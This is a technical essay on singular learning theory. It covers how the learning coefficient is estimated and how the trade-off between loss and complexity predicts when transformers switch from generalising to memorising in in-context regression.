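Barbier and colleagues developed a separate theory for such networks. The width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$, and the number of examples grows as $d^2$, so the number of examples stays proportional to the number of parameters. A "teacher" network with random weights labels the data, and a "student" with the same architecture learns from them. The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning it averages its predictions over the exact posterior and no other method has a lower expected error.

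For networks with one hidden layer and a typical activation function, the theory predicts two phases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without identifying any of the teacher's neurons. Past a critical amount of data, individual student neurons begin to align with teacher neurons, starting with those that affect the output most. In deeper networks, the early layers align before the later ones, and learning a deeper teacher takes more data. Ordinary training may not find these solutions. Barbier and colleagues' experiments suggest the training time needed to find them grows exponentially with $d$ for some teachers.

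Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out when the student learns each feature, meaning the set of incoming weights of one teacher neuron. Let $v_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the output, $s^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels and $\varepsilon$ the student's remaining error. The student learns the feature when

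$$\frac{n\,v_i^2}{d\,(s^2 + \varepsilon)} > \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ depends only on the activation function. As data accumulates, the features cross this threshold one at a time, each with a sudden jump.

This condition also weighs fit against complexity, but without the factor of $\log n$. For one cubic activation function, Nguyen and Barbier's formula gives $\tau \approx 1.46$. A feature has about $d$ free weights, so the fixed-model equation would set the complexity gap to $d/2$. With its constant term left out, that equation has $\log n$ in place of $\tau$. At 100,000 examples $\log n$ is 11.5, which puts the crossover about eight times too late. The difference comes from the prior, which keeps its width in a fixed model while the posterior for each weight narrows as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Here the $d$ weights of a feature form a vector of length 1, so each is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$,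 and the prior for each weight also narrows as the network grows.

If the strengths fall as $v_i \propto i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ above 1/2, the number of features the student can learn grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until it has learned them all. For $\beta = 1$, learning the tenth feature takes roughly 100 times as much data as learning the first, and quadrupling the data doubles the number of learned features and halves the error. Once the student has learned every feature, quadrupling the data cuts the error to a quarter.

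A second hidden layer changes the order in which features are learned. Nothing is learnable until the number of examples $n$ is of order $k_1 d$, where $k_1$ is the width of the first layer. The whole first layer and the strongest features of the second then appear in a single jump, because neither layer is useful without the other. With $d = k_1 = 1{,}000$, this happens at around a million examples, before constant factors, whereas a one-layer student can learn its strongest feature at around a thousand. Doubling $k_1$ doubles the data needed for the jump.

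These predictions have a narrower basis than Watanabe's theorem. Nguyen and Barbier derived them with heuristic methods from statistical physics. Their simulations started with the learnable features at the correct values, which tests the predicted errors but not the predicted number of learnable features. The sudden jumps also depend on an activation function with no quadratic component, such as tanh. The same theory gives no transition for a single ReLU feature.

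The Bayes-optimal student always has the same width as its teacher, so widening it also changes the task. Nguyen and Barbier instead kept the task fixed, using a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and trained students of different widths on its data with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Test error fell as width increased up to a critical width close to the predicted number of learnable features, because wider students could learn more features. Beyond that width, test error rose, which Nguyen and Barbier attribute to the extra neurons fitting features that the dataset was too small to reveal.

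## Measuring the gaps on small models and extrapolating

For most networks, nobody has derived how either gap depends on size. The alternative is to measure both gaps in a series of small models and extrapolate to the large one:

1. Choose model sizes that grow in a fixed way, such as by doubling the width at constant depth, and set one size aside for the final test.
2. Obtain a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of each solution at each size.
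3. Check each checkpoint's behaviour and internal mechanism to confirm that it carries out the intended algorithm.
4. Measure both solutions' losses on the same new data.
5. Estimate both values of $\lambda$ with the same sampler and settings.
6. Fit a trend to each gap.
7. Forecast the gaps and the crossover at the size set aside, then measure them there.

### Obtaining the checkpoints and their losses

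Training may not reach both solutions at every size. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, only 168 of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53 went from memorising to generalising. To obtain a missing solution, researchers can change the training data to favour it, save a checkpoint partway through training, or copy the solution from a smaller network and train it further. A copy's weights may have an unusually high $\lambda$, so it helps to have several independent checkpoints of each solution.

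Both solutions must also come from the same architecture. The same study compared a wide ReLU network that memorised a sine-wave task with a small linear model that generalised, and the memorising network had the lower $\lambda$. That difference is not a complexity gap, because the two solutions have different parameter spaces and so do not compete for posterior weight.

To tell two algorithms apart by behaviour, we need inputs on which they disagree. For the bracket task, a closing bracket followed by an opening one is enough, because the numbers match but the brackets do not nest. Models can still solve the same tasks by different methods, as the two-layer and four-layer models did on new tasks in the modular arithmetic experiments of He and colleagues. To check the mechanism, we might switch off the parts of the network that the algorithm supposedly uses and see whether the output changes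 as expected.

Evaluating both solutions on the same test examples makes the measured loss gap much more precise. Suppose each solution's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. With a separate set of 10,000 examples for each solution, the gap has a standard error of 0.014, which is too large to reliably detect a true gap of 0.01. If both solutions use the same 10,000 examples and their losses have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error falls to 0.0014.

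The checkpoints also need to be trained on plenty of data, because the equation uses achievable losses and a network trained on few examples overfits. For a Bayesian learner, overfitting adds about $\lambda/n$ to the loss. With 10,000 training examples and $\lambda$ values of 100 and 120, it adds 0.010 and 0.012, so a true loss gap of 0.010 would be measured as 0.008. The excess can differ for a network trained by SGD.

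### How the estimator works

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced starts at a checkpoint $w^*$ and takes many small, noisy steps around it. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon.$$

The first term moves the weights towards lower loss on a small batch of data, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest and calculates

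$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss} - \text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

This works because of the volume law. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below $t$ grows as $t^\lambda$, and the sampler weights each setting with excess loss $t$ by $e^{-n\beta t}$, the average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

The standard choice for the inverse temperature $\beta$ is $1/\log n$. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.00138 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 100. An error of 0.0001 in the loss at the checkpoint would change the estimate of $\lambda$ by about 7.

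### Step size, temperature and pull

The step size $\epsilon$ affects how accurately the sampler explores its target distribution. If the steps are too small, the sampler stays too close to the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down.

Larger models tend to need smaller steps. In a quadratic bowl whose excess loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, SGLD becomes unstable when $\epsilon(n\beta h + \gamma)$ exceeds 4. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest determines how many steps of that size the sampler needs. A step size that works in a small model may be unstable in a larger one with a steeper direction, and reducing it requires a longer run. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* therefore recommends tuning the settings separately for each model size.

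Temperature and pull are different, because they change the distribution itself. In the same quadratic bowl, a perfect sampler would estimate the direction's contribution to $\lambda$ as

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

instead of the correct 1/2. With $n\beta = 72{,}400$ and $\gamma = 1$, a direction with curvature $h = 0.001$ contributes 0.49. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, even a direction with curvature 1 contributes only 0.045. A strong pull makes the network look simpler than it is, and the size of the error depends on the solution's curvatures.

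Temperature also determines which sample size the estimate applies to. Apart from sampling noise and the pull, $n\beta$ times the average excess loss is the rate at which the complexity part of the free energy grows with the log of the sample size, measured at $n\beta$ examples. For a crossover near 20,000 examples, estimates with $n\beta$ somewhat below and above 20,000 should therefore agree. If they differ substantially, a single $\lambda$ does not describe the free energy well in that range.

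These settings complicate comparisons across sizes. Lau and colleagues keep all settings the same when they compare networks of one architecture, but networks of different sizes need different step sizes. A reasonable compromise is to use the same settings for both solutions at each size, keep $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ the same at every size, and adjust only the step size and the number of steps. The complexity gap should then stay about the same when the settings change slightly.

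### Signs of a bad estimate

A negative estimate means that the sampler's average loss was lower than the checkpoint's loss. Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 100 and $n\beta$ is 72,400, but training stopped at a loss 0.002 above the nearby minimum. The estimate is then $100 - 145 = -45$. A smaller error is harder to notice. If training stopped only 0.0005 above the minimum, the estimate would be a plausible 64.

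The sampler can also drift from a true local minimum into a region with lower loss. The risk is greater for the simpler solution because the more complex one may lie nearby with a lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull can prevent the drift, but each can make the estimate too low.

Another remedy is to replace the training labels with the network's own outputs, which makes the checkpoint a global minimum. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* did this for linear networks during training, and the estimates rose as the networks moved to maps of higher rank. However, replacing the labels treats the solution as the true function, as Aoyagi's formula does.

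Two further checks help even when the estimate is positive:

- The loss should rise at first and then level off. If it is still rising slowly at the end of the run, the estimate may be far too low.
- Lau and colleagues calculate how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed steps, and recommend an average of 90–95%. A lower rate calls for smaller steps, although the paper prints the opposite advice.

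The amount of data used for the estimate matters too. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* estimated $\lambda$ for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 with 500 examples, and the estimates were below the theoretical values. A simple explanation is that 500 examples can constrain at most 500 of the 1,001 coefficients at degree 1,000, so even a perfect sampler would give at most 250 where the true $\lambda$ is 500.5. Very flat directions would lower the estimate further. The paper instead suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes the model degenerate, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model is not degenerate in that sense.

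### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator because Aoyagi's formula gives exact values for them. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with up to about 100 million parameters and retuned the sampler for each size range.

| Approximate parameters | Step size | Steps | Examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
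| 10,000 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range, including for checkpoints from SGD. But Aoyagi's formula covers only the most degenerate weights, and the test used random weights. *From Global to Local* points out that the estimates were therefore compared with a lower bound on each network's true value.

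*From Global to Local* corrected this by constructing weights whose own $\lambda$ can be calculated. It tested five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters at the most degenerate weights, and on networks with up to about 10,000 parameters at more typical ones. Each sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs broke down at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks correctly by $\lambda$ more often, although a correct ranking gives the sign of a complexity gap, not its size.

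The most worrying result for crossover predictions is that the errors depended on how degenerate the weights were. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical weights but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at typical weights, with little or no such error at the most degenerate ones. If the simpler solution has highly degenerate weights and the more complex one has typical weights, both patterns inflate the estimated complexity gap and make the predicted crossover too late.

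Errors that affect both solutions equally do less harm. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* estimated $\lambda$ for linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the rank $r$. The fitted curve is $87.3r - 0.429r^2$, while the theoretical value is $100r - 0.5r^2$. For ranks 50 and 60, the theoretical values are 3,750 and 4,200, a gap of 450. The fitted curve gives a gap of about 401, 11% too small.

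Evidence for nonlinear networks is weaker. In a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* found that SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the full dataset at every step. This shows that small batches did little harm there, but not that either estimate was correct. For a four-layer transformer, *From Global to Local* could compare samplers only on consistency, and an adaptive sampler was more consistent than plain SGLD. There is also no general guarantee that SGLD converges, because existing proofs assume that gradients grow only moderately with distance from the minimum, which is false for linear networks with two or more layers.

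### Estimates across a language model family

*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by Urdshals, Lau and co-workers, estimated $\lambda$ for nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes them well suited to studying the effect of size. The estimates were only in the hundreds, and the paper lists such low values among the problems with current methods.

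The settings may account for much of this. The study used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$ because the theoretically justified temperature did not give stable estimates. At these values, as in the example above, a direction with curvature 1 contributes only 0.045.

The step size also fell from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for the largest, while the number of steps fell from 200 to 100. The product of the two fell by a factor of about 670, compared with a factor of 5 in the linear-network tests. The Pythia study used an adaptive sampler, so these figures do not directly measure how far it explored. But if the adaptation did not fully compensate for this, the estimates would be too low for larger models relative to smaller ones, which would distort any trend with size.

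The study gives better support for comparing checkpoints of the same model. It rounded each model's weights to a limited number of levels and recorded the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Both quantities generally rise during training, so some of this correlation would be expected even with rough estimates.

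The paper focuses on comparisons within a single model, citing the poorly understood effect of temperature. Its estimates also describe whole language models rather than two competing solutions, so they do not provide a complexity gap at any model size.

### How errors in λ affect the crossover

Suppose the estimates are 100 for the simpler solution and 120 for the more complex one, each with an independent error of 10%. The errors are 10 and 12, so the complexity gap is

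$$20 \pm \sqrt{10^2 + 12^2} \approx 20 \pm 16.$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and no constant, a complexity gap of 20 puts the crossover at about 19,800 examples. Complexity gaps of 4 and 36 put it at about 3,200 and 38,000, a twelvefold range. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 10% chance that the solution with the higher estimated $\lambda$ has the lower true $\lambda$.

To know this gap to within 20%, we would need to know each $\lambda$ to within about 2.6%. Averaging 16 independent estimates for each solution would be enough if the errors were purely random. One estimate took 3.5 GPU-hours for the largest Pythia model. At that rate, all 32 estimates would take 112 GPU-hours. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the estimates share.

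Using the same data and settings for both solutions can make their errors similar, which reduces the error in the gap. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the gap becomes $20 \pm 5$. If both estimates are exactly 10% too low, the gap is 18 and the crossover falls only to about 17,600. Researchers can test whether the errors are similar by repeating both estimates with several settings and recording how much the gap varies, as well as how much each $\lambda$ varies.

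If the complexity gap has a 20% error and the loss gap has an independent 14% error, the error is about 24% in their ratio and about 27% in a crossover near 20,000 examples. If a crossover is observable at one of the small sizes, the crossover equation also gives the constant at that size, though that value may not hold for a larger network.

### Fitting the trends and testing the forecast

Calculating the complexity gap at each size and fitting a trend to the gaps is better than fitting the two $\lambda$ values separately, because errors partly cancel within each size. The uncertainty still grows the further we extrapolate. Suppose we measure the gap at four sizes, each twice the last, with an independent error of about 20% at each size, and fit a power law. The table shows the forecast error if the power law is correct.

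| Forecast size relative to the largest measured | Typical error in the forecast gap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | Factor of 1.3 |
| 8 times | Factor of 1.5 |
| 128 times | Factor of 2.2 |

Fitting the wrong type of curve can cause a larger error than noisy measurements. In the linear networks with 10 inputs and outputs, the exact complexity gap between the rank-3 and rank-5 solutions is 5.5 at width 5 and 3 at width 10. A power law through these values predicts a gap of 2.1 at width 15 and a crossover at about 1,540 examples. The exact formula gives a gap of 0.5 and a crossover at 282 examples. More samples at widths 5 and 10 would make the wrong forecast look more precise without correcting it, but measuring the gap at width 15 would reveal the mistake.

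The model size held out to test the forecast should be larger than every size used for the fit, and the forecast should be fixed before anyone measures that size. Both gaps need checking, because errors in them can cancel and produce the right crossover by accident. The crossover should also be checked directly, by sampling the posterior with different amounts of data. Correct gaps can still give the wrong crossover if the constant has changed. If the forecast fails at twice the largest fitted size, there is little reason to trust it at 128 times that size.

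## Checking the prediction on transformers that first generalise and then memorise

To test a predicted crossover, we need a network with two known solutions and a way to change the gaps between them. In-context regression offers both if the hidden vectors in the prompts come from a fixed list. A transformer can then memorise the list or learn a method that works for any hidden vector. With a list of moderate length, it often learns the general method first and switches to memorising later. In these cases the general method is simpler, but memorising is more accurate on the training tasks.

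### The ridge and memorising predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew $M$ eight-component vectors from a standard normal distribution and used the same list throughout training. Each vector $t$ is a task, and $M$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one task from the list to label 16 random inputs $x$ with $y = t \cdot x + \text{noise}$. The transformer predicts each label from the examples before it. The inputs and the noise are new in every sequence, but the tasks repeat.

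Two ideal methods serve as reference points. Both estimate $t$ by Bayes' rule, but they start from different priors. The *ridge predictor* assumes that $t$ could be any vector from the normal distribution. Its estimate from the earlier inputs $X$ and labels $y$ is

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The *memorising predictor*, which the papers call dMMSE, assumes that $t$ is one of the $M$ listed tasks. It averages over the list and gives task $t_m$ a weight proportional to

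$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Suppose the tasks are one-dimensional, the list contains only the tasks 1 and −1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. After a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the ridge estimate is 0.44. The memorising estimate is 0.999, because the example is about 3,000 times more likely under task 1 than under task −1. The memorising predictor is almost certainly right if the true task is on the list, but ridge is much closer if the true task is a new one near 0.5.

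On training tasks, no method has a lower expected error than the memorising predictor. Its loss advantage over the generalising predictor shrinks as the list of training tasks grows, because a long list covers the space of possible tasks and the two predictors then give similar answers. A longer list should also raise the memorising solution's $\lambda$, since the network has more to store. Both changes push the crossover towards larger sample sizes.

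Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of tasks, which lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ for an eight-layer transformer. Training on more sequences moved the model towards the memorising predictor below this threshold, and towards ridge above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

### Loss and complexity in a 2.65-million-parameter model

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) asked whether the free energy formula explains this pattern. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks and on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps with 1,024 new sequences per step. They compared the transformer's outputs with both ideal predictors and recorded its loss on new tasks.

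| Training tasks | What the model does | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Memorises directly | 40 |
| 16 | Approaches ridge, then memorises | 2,570 |
| 64 | Approaches ridge, then memorises | 9,200 |
| 128 | Approaches ridge, then memorises | 14,700 |
| 256 | Approaches ridge, then ends between the two | 29,700 |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge and stays there | 28,300 or later |

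Their explanation has three cases. With very few tasks, the memorising solution should have both the lower loss and the lower $\lambda$, so ridge is never ahead. With an intermediate number, the memorising solution still has the lower loss but has the higher $\lambda$, so ridge leads at first and is overtaken later. With many tasks, the loss gap is small and the complexity gap is large, so training ends before the memorising solution overtakes ridge.

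The measurements partly support this account. The loss gap between the ideal predictors shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the trained transformers reach losses close to those of the predictor they resemble. Ideal predictors have no parameters and therefore no $\lambda$, so Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for the fully trained transformers by sampling around their weights. The memorising models' $\lambda$ rises with the number of tasks and passes ridge's $\lambda$ at about the number where the temporary ridge stage first appears.

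Above 32 tasks, however, the memorising models' estimated $\lambda$ stops rising. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the transformers may only partly approximate the memorising predictor. Between 32 and 128 tasks, the step at which the model begins to leave ridge rises from 3,180 to 14,700. If the estimates are right, the shrinking loss gap must explain this delay, because the complexity gap isn't growing. No run with 362 or more tasks ended in the memorising solution, so nobody has measured its $\lambda$ in the range where it would have to be much higher for the explanation to hold.

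The estimates are also uncertain. The sampling runs had not settled for models trained on few tasks, which represent the memorising solution. The temperature setting, $n\beta = 30$, makes the estimates describe complexity at around 30 examples, whereas the models moved away from the ridge solution after millions of examples.

A rough calculation shows that the formula gives the wrong time for the switch if we count each training sequence as one example. With 64 tasks, ridge has seen five examples by the sixth label in each sequence. These cover only five of the eight directions, so its expected squared error is about 3. By then the memorising predictor has nearly always identified the task. With a noise variance of 0.125, a squared error of 3 lowers ridge's log-likelihood by $3/(2 \times 0.125) = 12$ per sequence, from this one label. With a complexity gap of 1,000 and no constant, the crossover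 would come at about 520 sequences, or halfway through the first training step.

The transformer began to move away from the ridge solution at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences. By then the memorising solution's gain in fit was at least 113 million. The $\lambda \log n$ term could offset at most 21 million of this, even with $\lambda$ at its maximum of half the parameter count. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the two solutions and the direction in which the switch moves as the list grows, but not using the formula's sample size to forecast the training step.

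Carroll and colleagues also tracked $\lambda$ during training. For some list lengths at the lower end of the intermediate range, it jumped at about the time the model began to move away from ridge, as expected if a more complex solution was taking over. For longer lists the jump was weaker or absent. In those runs, $\lambda$ was already falling around the time of the switch, as it did in almost all the models, and this may have hidden any rise.

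### Why the models with many tasks stay with ridge

The formula implies that memorising always overtakes ridge eventually, as long as the network can do it more accurately than ridge. But the models with 362 or more tasks never switched from ridge to memorising. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and a basic difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as explanations, but reached no firm conclusion. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two separate thresholds in a related task and attributed one to a race between circuits and the other to limited capacity.

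Too little training is harder to dismiss as an explanation than the table suggests. A model can approach both predictors at once, so measuring only its distance to ridge can miss slow movement towards memorising. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured both distances in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In some of their runs above the supposed threshold, the model moved closer to ridge, but it approached the memorising predictor even faster. However, Raventós and colleagues trained their small model four times as long and found the threshold in the same place.

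An appendix by Carroll and colleagues repeats the experiment with three smaller transformers. Of the four models, the smallest has one attention head and a width of 128, and the others have four heads and widths of 128, 256 and 512. The same stages appeared in each, and the threshold rose slightly with size, so larger models memorised somewhat longer lists. We would expect this rise if size widened the loss gap or narrowed the complexity gap. But the embedding and feed-forward layers grew together, and all four models had two layers, so the comparison does not test the effect of depth.

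### Generalising as an early stage of memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives a different account, which doesn't require two regions of parameter space to compete. It studies the same regression task with kernel regression, which compares prompts using a fixed measure of similarity and has a single best fit for each dataset. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns the polynomial terms of the memorising predictor, starting with the simplest. It first learns the average training task. Adding the terms up to degree three then gives roughly the ridge predictor, and adding the higher terms gives the memorising predictor.

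Their theory predicts that, with 16 tasks in five dimensions, the loss on new tasks falls and then rises, and experiments with up to 50,000 prompts agree. So the fall and rise that Carroll and colleagues saw in transformers does not by itself show that the network moved from one solution to another.

Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers after removing the training tasks' higher-order statistics, which describe how the tasks' distribution differs from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Memorisation came much later, although the number of tasks stayed the same. They conclude that the shape of the tasks' distribution affects when memorisation happens more than the number of tasks does.

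This is compatible with a trade-off between loss and complexity. Each added term lowers the loss and makes the function more complex, so the posterior could pass through many small crossovers instead of one large one. But it also means that "ridge" and "memorising" may be two points on a gradual path. If so, a single loss gap and a single complexity gap would describe the change poorly.

### A crossover formula with three fitted parameters

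Carroll and colleagues compared trends, not predicted and observed crossover times. Wurgaft and colleagues went further and fitted a formula to the whole course of training. They used three settings, each with a fixed list of tasks:

- **Balls and urns.** The model sees coloured balls drawn from one urn and predicts the colour of the next. The memorising predictor works out which known urn it is, and the generalising predictor counts the colours.
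- **Linear regression.** This is the same kind of task as above.
- **Classification.** The model labels a noisy item after seeing other noisy items with their labels, one of which is a version of the same item. The memorising predictor recalls the label from training, and the generalising predictor copies it from the prompt.

For every combination of prompt length, task dimension and width, they trained 11 transformers on lists of different lengths. They then made 72 maps of how close the models' outputs were to each of the two predictors as the number of training steps and tasks varied.

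In their formula, $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's loss minus the memorising predictor's loss, and $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. The log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - P, \qquad P = \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit and have nothing to do with the sampler settings of the same names. The formula follows from three assumptions:

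1. Before training, a predictor with complexity $K$ has a probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. This gives the penalty $P$.
2. Each effective example favours the memorising predictor by $\Delta L$ on average.
3. SGD learns less from its data than an ideal Bayesian learner would. If the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ during training, its running total grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so $N$ steps count as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ effective examples.

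To estimate $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor, together with any data it needs, such as the list of tasks. They tried four compression programs and used the size of the smallest resulting file. $K_{\text{mem}}$ therefore grows with the length of the list, while $K_{\text{gen}}$ does not depend on it.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{P}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

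Suppose $K_{\text{mem}}$ is 100,000 bits, $K_{\text{gen}}$ is 10,000 bits, the loss gap is 0.5, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The penalty is then 150, and the crossover comes at $300^2$, or about 90,000 steps. Adding tasks raises the penalty and lowers the loss gap, so the time to memorise should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

The formula also predicts the transformer's outputs as an average of the two ideal predictors, weighted by their probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to the transformer's outputs on 80% of each map and tested the fit on the other 20%. The table gives the fit averaged over the maps. *Relative distance* is 0 when the transformer matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one.

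| Setting | Fit to the transformer's predictions | Correlation of fitted probability with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

This is a very good fit for a formula with three free numbers per map, and removing any of the three makes the fit clearly worse. But in three classification conditions with 16 dimensions, the transformers memorised short lists more readily than the formula predicted, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Code size evidently does not always reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

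The fit also doesn't establish what happens inside the network. A trained transformer is a single point in parameter space, so it cannot be partly in one region and partly in another. If its outputs look like a weighted average of two predictors, the function it computes is itself a blend. A gradual change in that blend fits Turnbull and Simon's account at least as well as it fits a posterior divided between two regions.

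### What the effect of width shows

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention. Most of their models had 32, 256 or 512 neurons in these layers. At the same number of tasks and training steps, wider models produced outputs closer to the memorising predictor's. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula at each width and found that $\beta$ fell exponentially as width increased. They suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less.

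In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from 150 to 42 and brings the crossover forward from 90,000 steps to 7,000. Raising the loss gap from 0.5 to 1.8 while keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 gives the same crossover. A wider network could therefore memorise earlier either because its complexity penalty is smaller or because it can carry out the memorising algorithm more accurately.

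The fit cannot test the second possibility, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated $\Delta L$ from the two ideal predictors, which are separate computer programs, and not from the losses that each network can achieve. The loss gap in the formula is therefore the same at every width, and $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are also the same. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can vary with width, so any effect of width has to appear in them, whatever its cause.

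Because $\gamma$ multiplies $\Delta L$ and has one value for a whole map, it can represent a change in the achievable loss gap only if width changes the gap by the same factor for every list. A shortage of capacity should matter most for long lists, and $\gamma$ cannot represent that difference.

Suppose $K_{\text{mem}}$ is proportional to the number of tasks $M$ and much larger than $K_{\text{gen}}$, so the penalty is roughly proportional to $M^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for 256 tasks is four times the penalty for 16. Suppose also that a wide network achieves the ideal loss gap for both task lists, while a narrow one achieves it for 16 tasks but reaches only half of it for 256. In the narrow network, the ratio of penalty to loss gap then grows by an extra factor of two from 16 tasks to 256. The formula cannot lower the loss gap, but it can reproduce the extra factor by making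 the penalty grow eightfold instead of fourfold, which requires $\beta = 0.75$. The fitted $\beta$ would therefore fall from 0.75 to 0.5 as the network widened, even though the true complexity penalty was the same at both widths.

The abruptness of the switch also gives some information. A higher $\beta$ needs a higher $\gamma$ to keep the crossover for 16 tasks in place, and together they make the predicted switch sharper, which a capacity limit might not do. But a fit that holds the loss gap fixed can only give the best compromise among its three parameters, and we cannot tell from its $\beta$ which gap moved.

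Two studies give reasons to take the loss gap seriously. Many of the transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate levelled off before they matched the memorising predictor, so the gap they achieved differed from the ideal one. Raventós and colleagues found that a wider embedding raised the task threshold in a small four-layer model but had no effect in their larger model over the range they tried. They suggest that the larger model already had enough capacity. If so, its achievable loss would change little with further width.

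The complexity gap could produce the same pattern. In the linear networks for which Aoyagi derived exact values, the gap shrinks to zero as the hidden layer widens and then stays there. In the one-input tanh networks, it hardly changes with width. Neither result establishes how the gap behaves in a transformer.

### A constant penalty and one that grows with log n

The penalty $P$ depends on the number of tasks but not on the amount of training. In Watanabe's expansion, the corresponding term is $\Delta\lambda \log n$, which keeps growing with $n$. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation is the special case in which both solutions have the same $\lambda$ and the penalty is just the difference in their constants, $\Delta c$. The crossover is then at $n = \Delta c/\Delta L$, with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ effective examples in place of $n$.

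The difference comes from how each theory counts parameter settings. Wurgaft and colleagues assign each predictor the total prior probability of the settings that implement it exactly, which does not depend on the data. Watanabe counts the settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and fewer qualify as $n$ grows.

The two penalties would be hard to distinguish using crossovers from a limited range. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, $\log N$ rises by only 25%, about as much as $N^{0.1}$. If the true penalty grew with $\log N$ and $\alpha$ were 0.5, a formula with a constant penalty could give almost the same crossovers with $\alpha = 0.6$. The high correlations are therefore not evidence that the penalty is constant. The reported tests removed parameters from the formula but did not try a logarithmic penalty.

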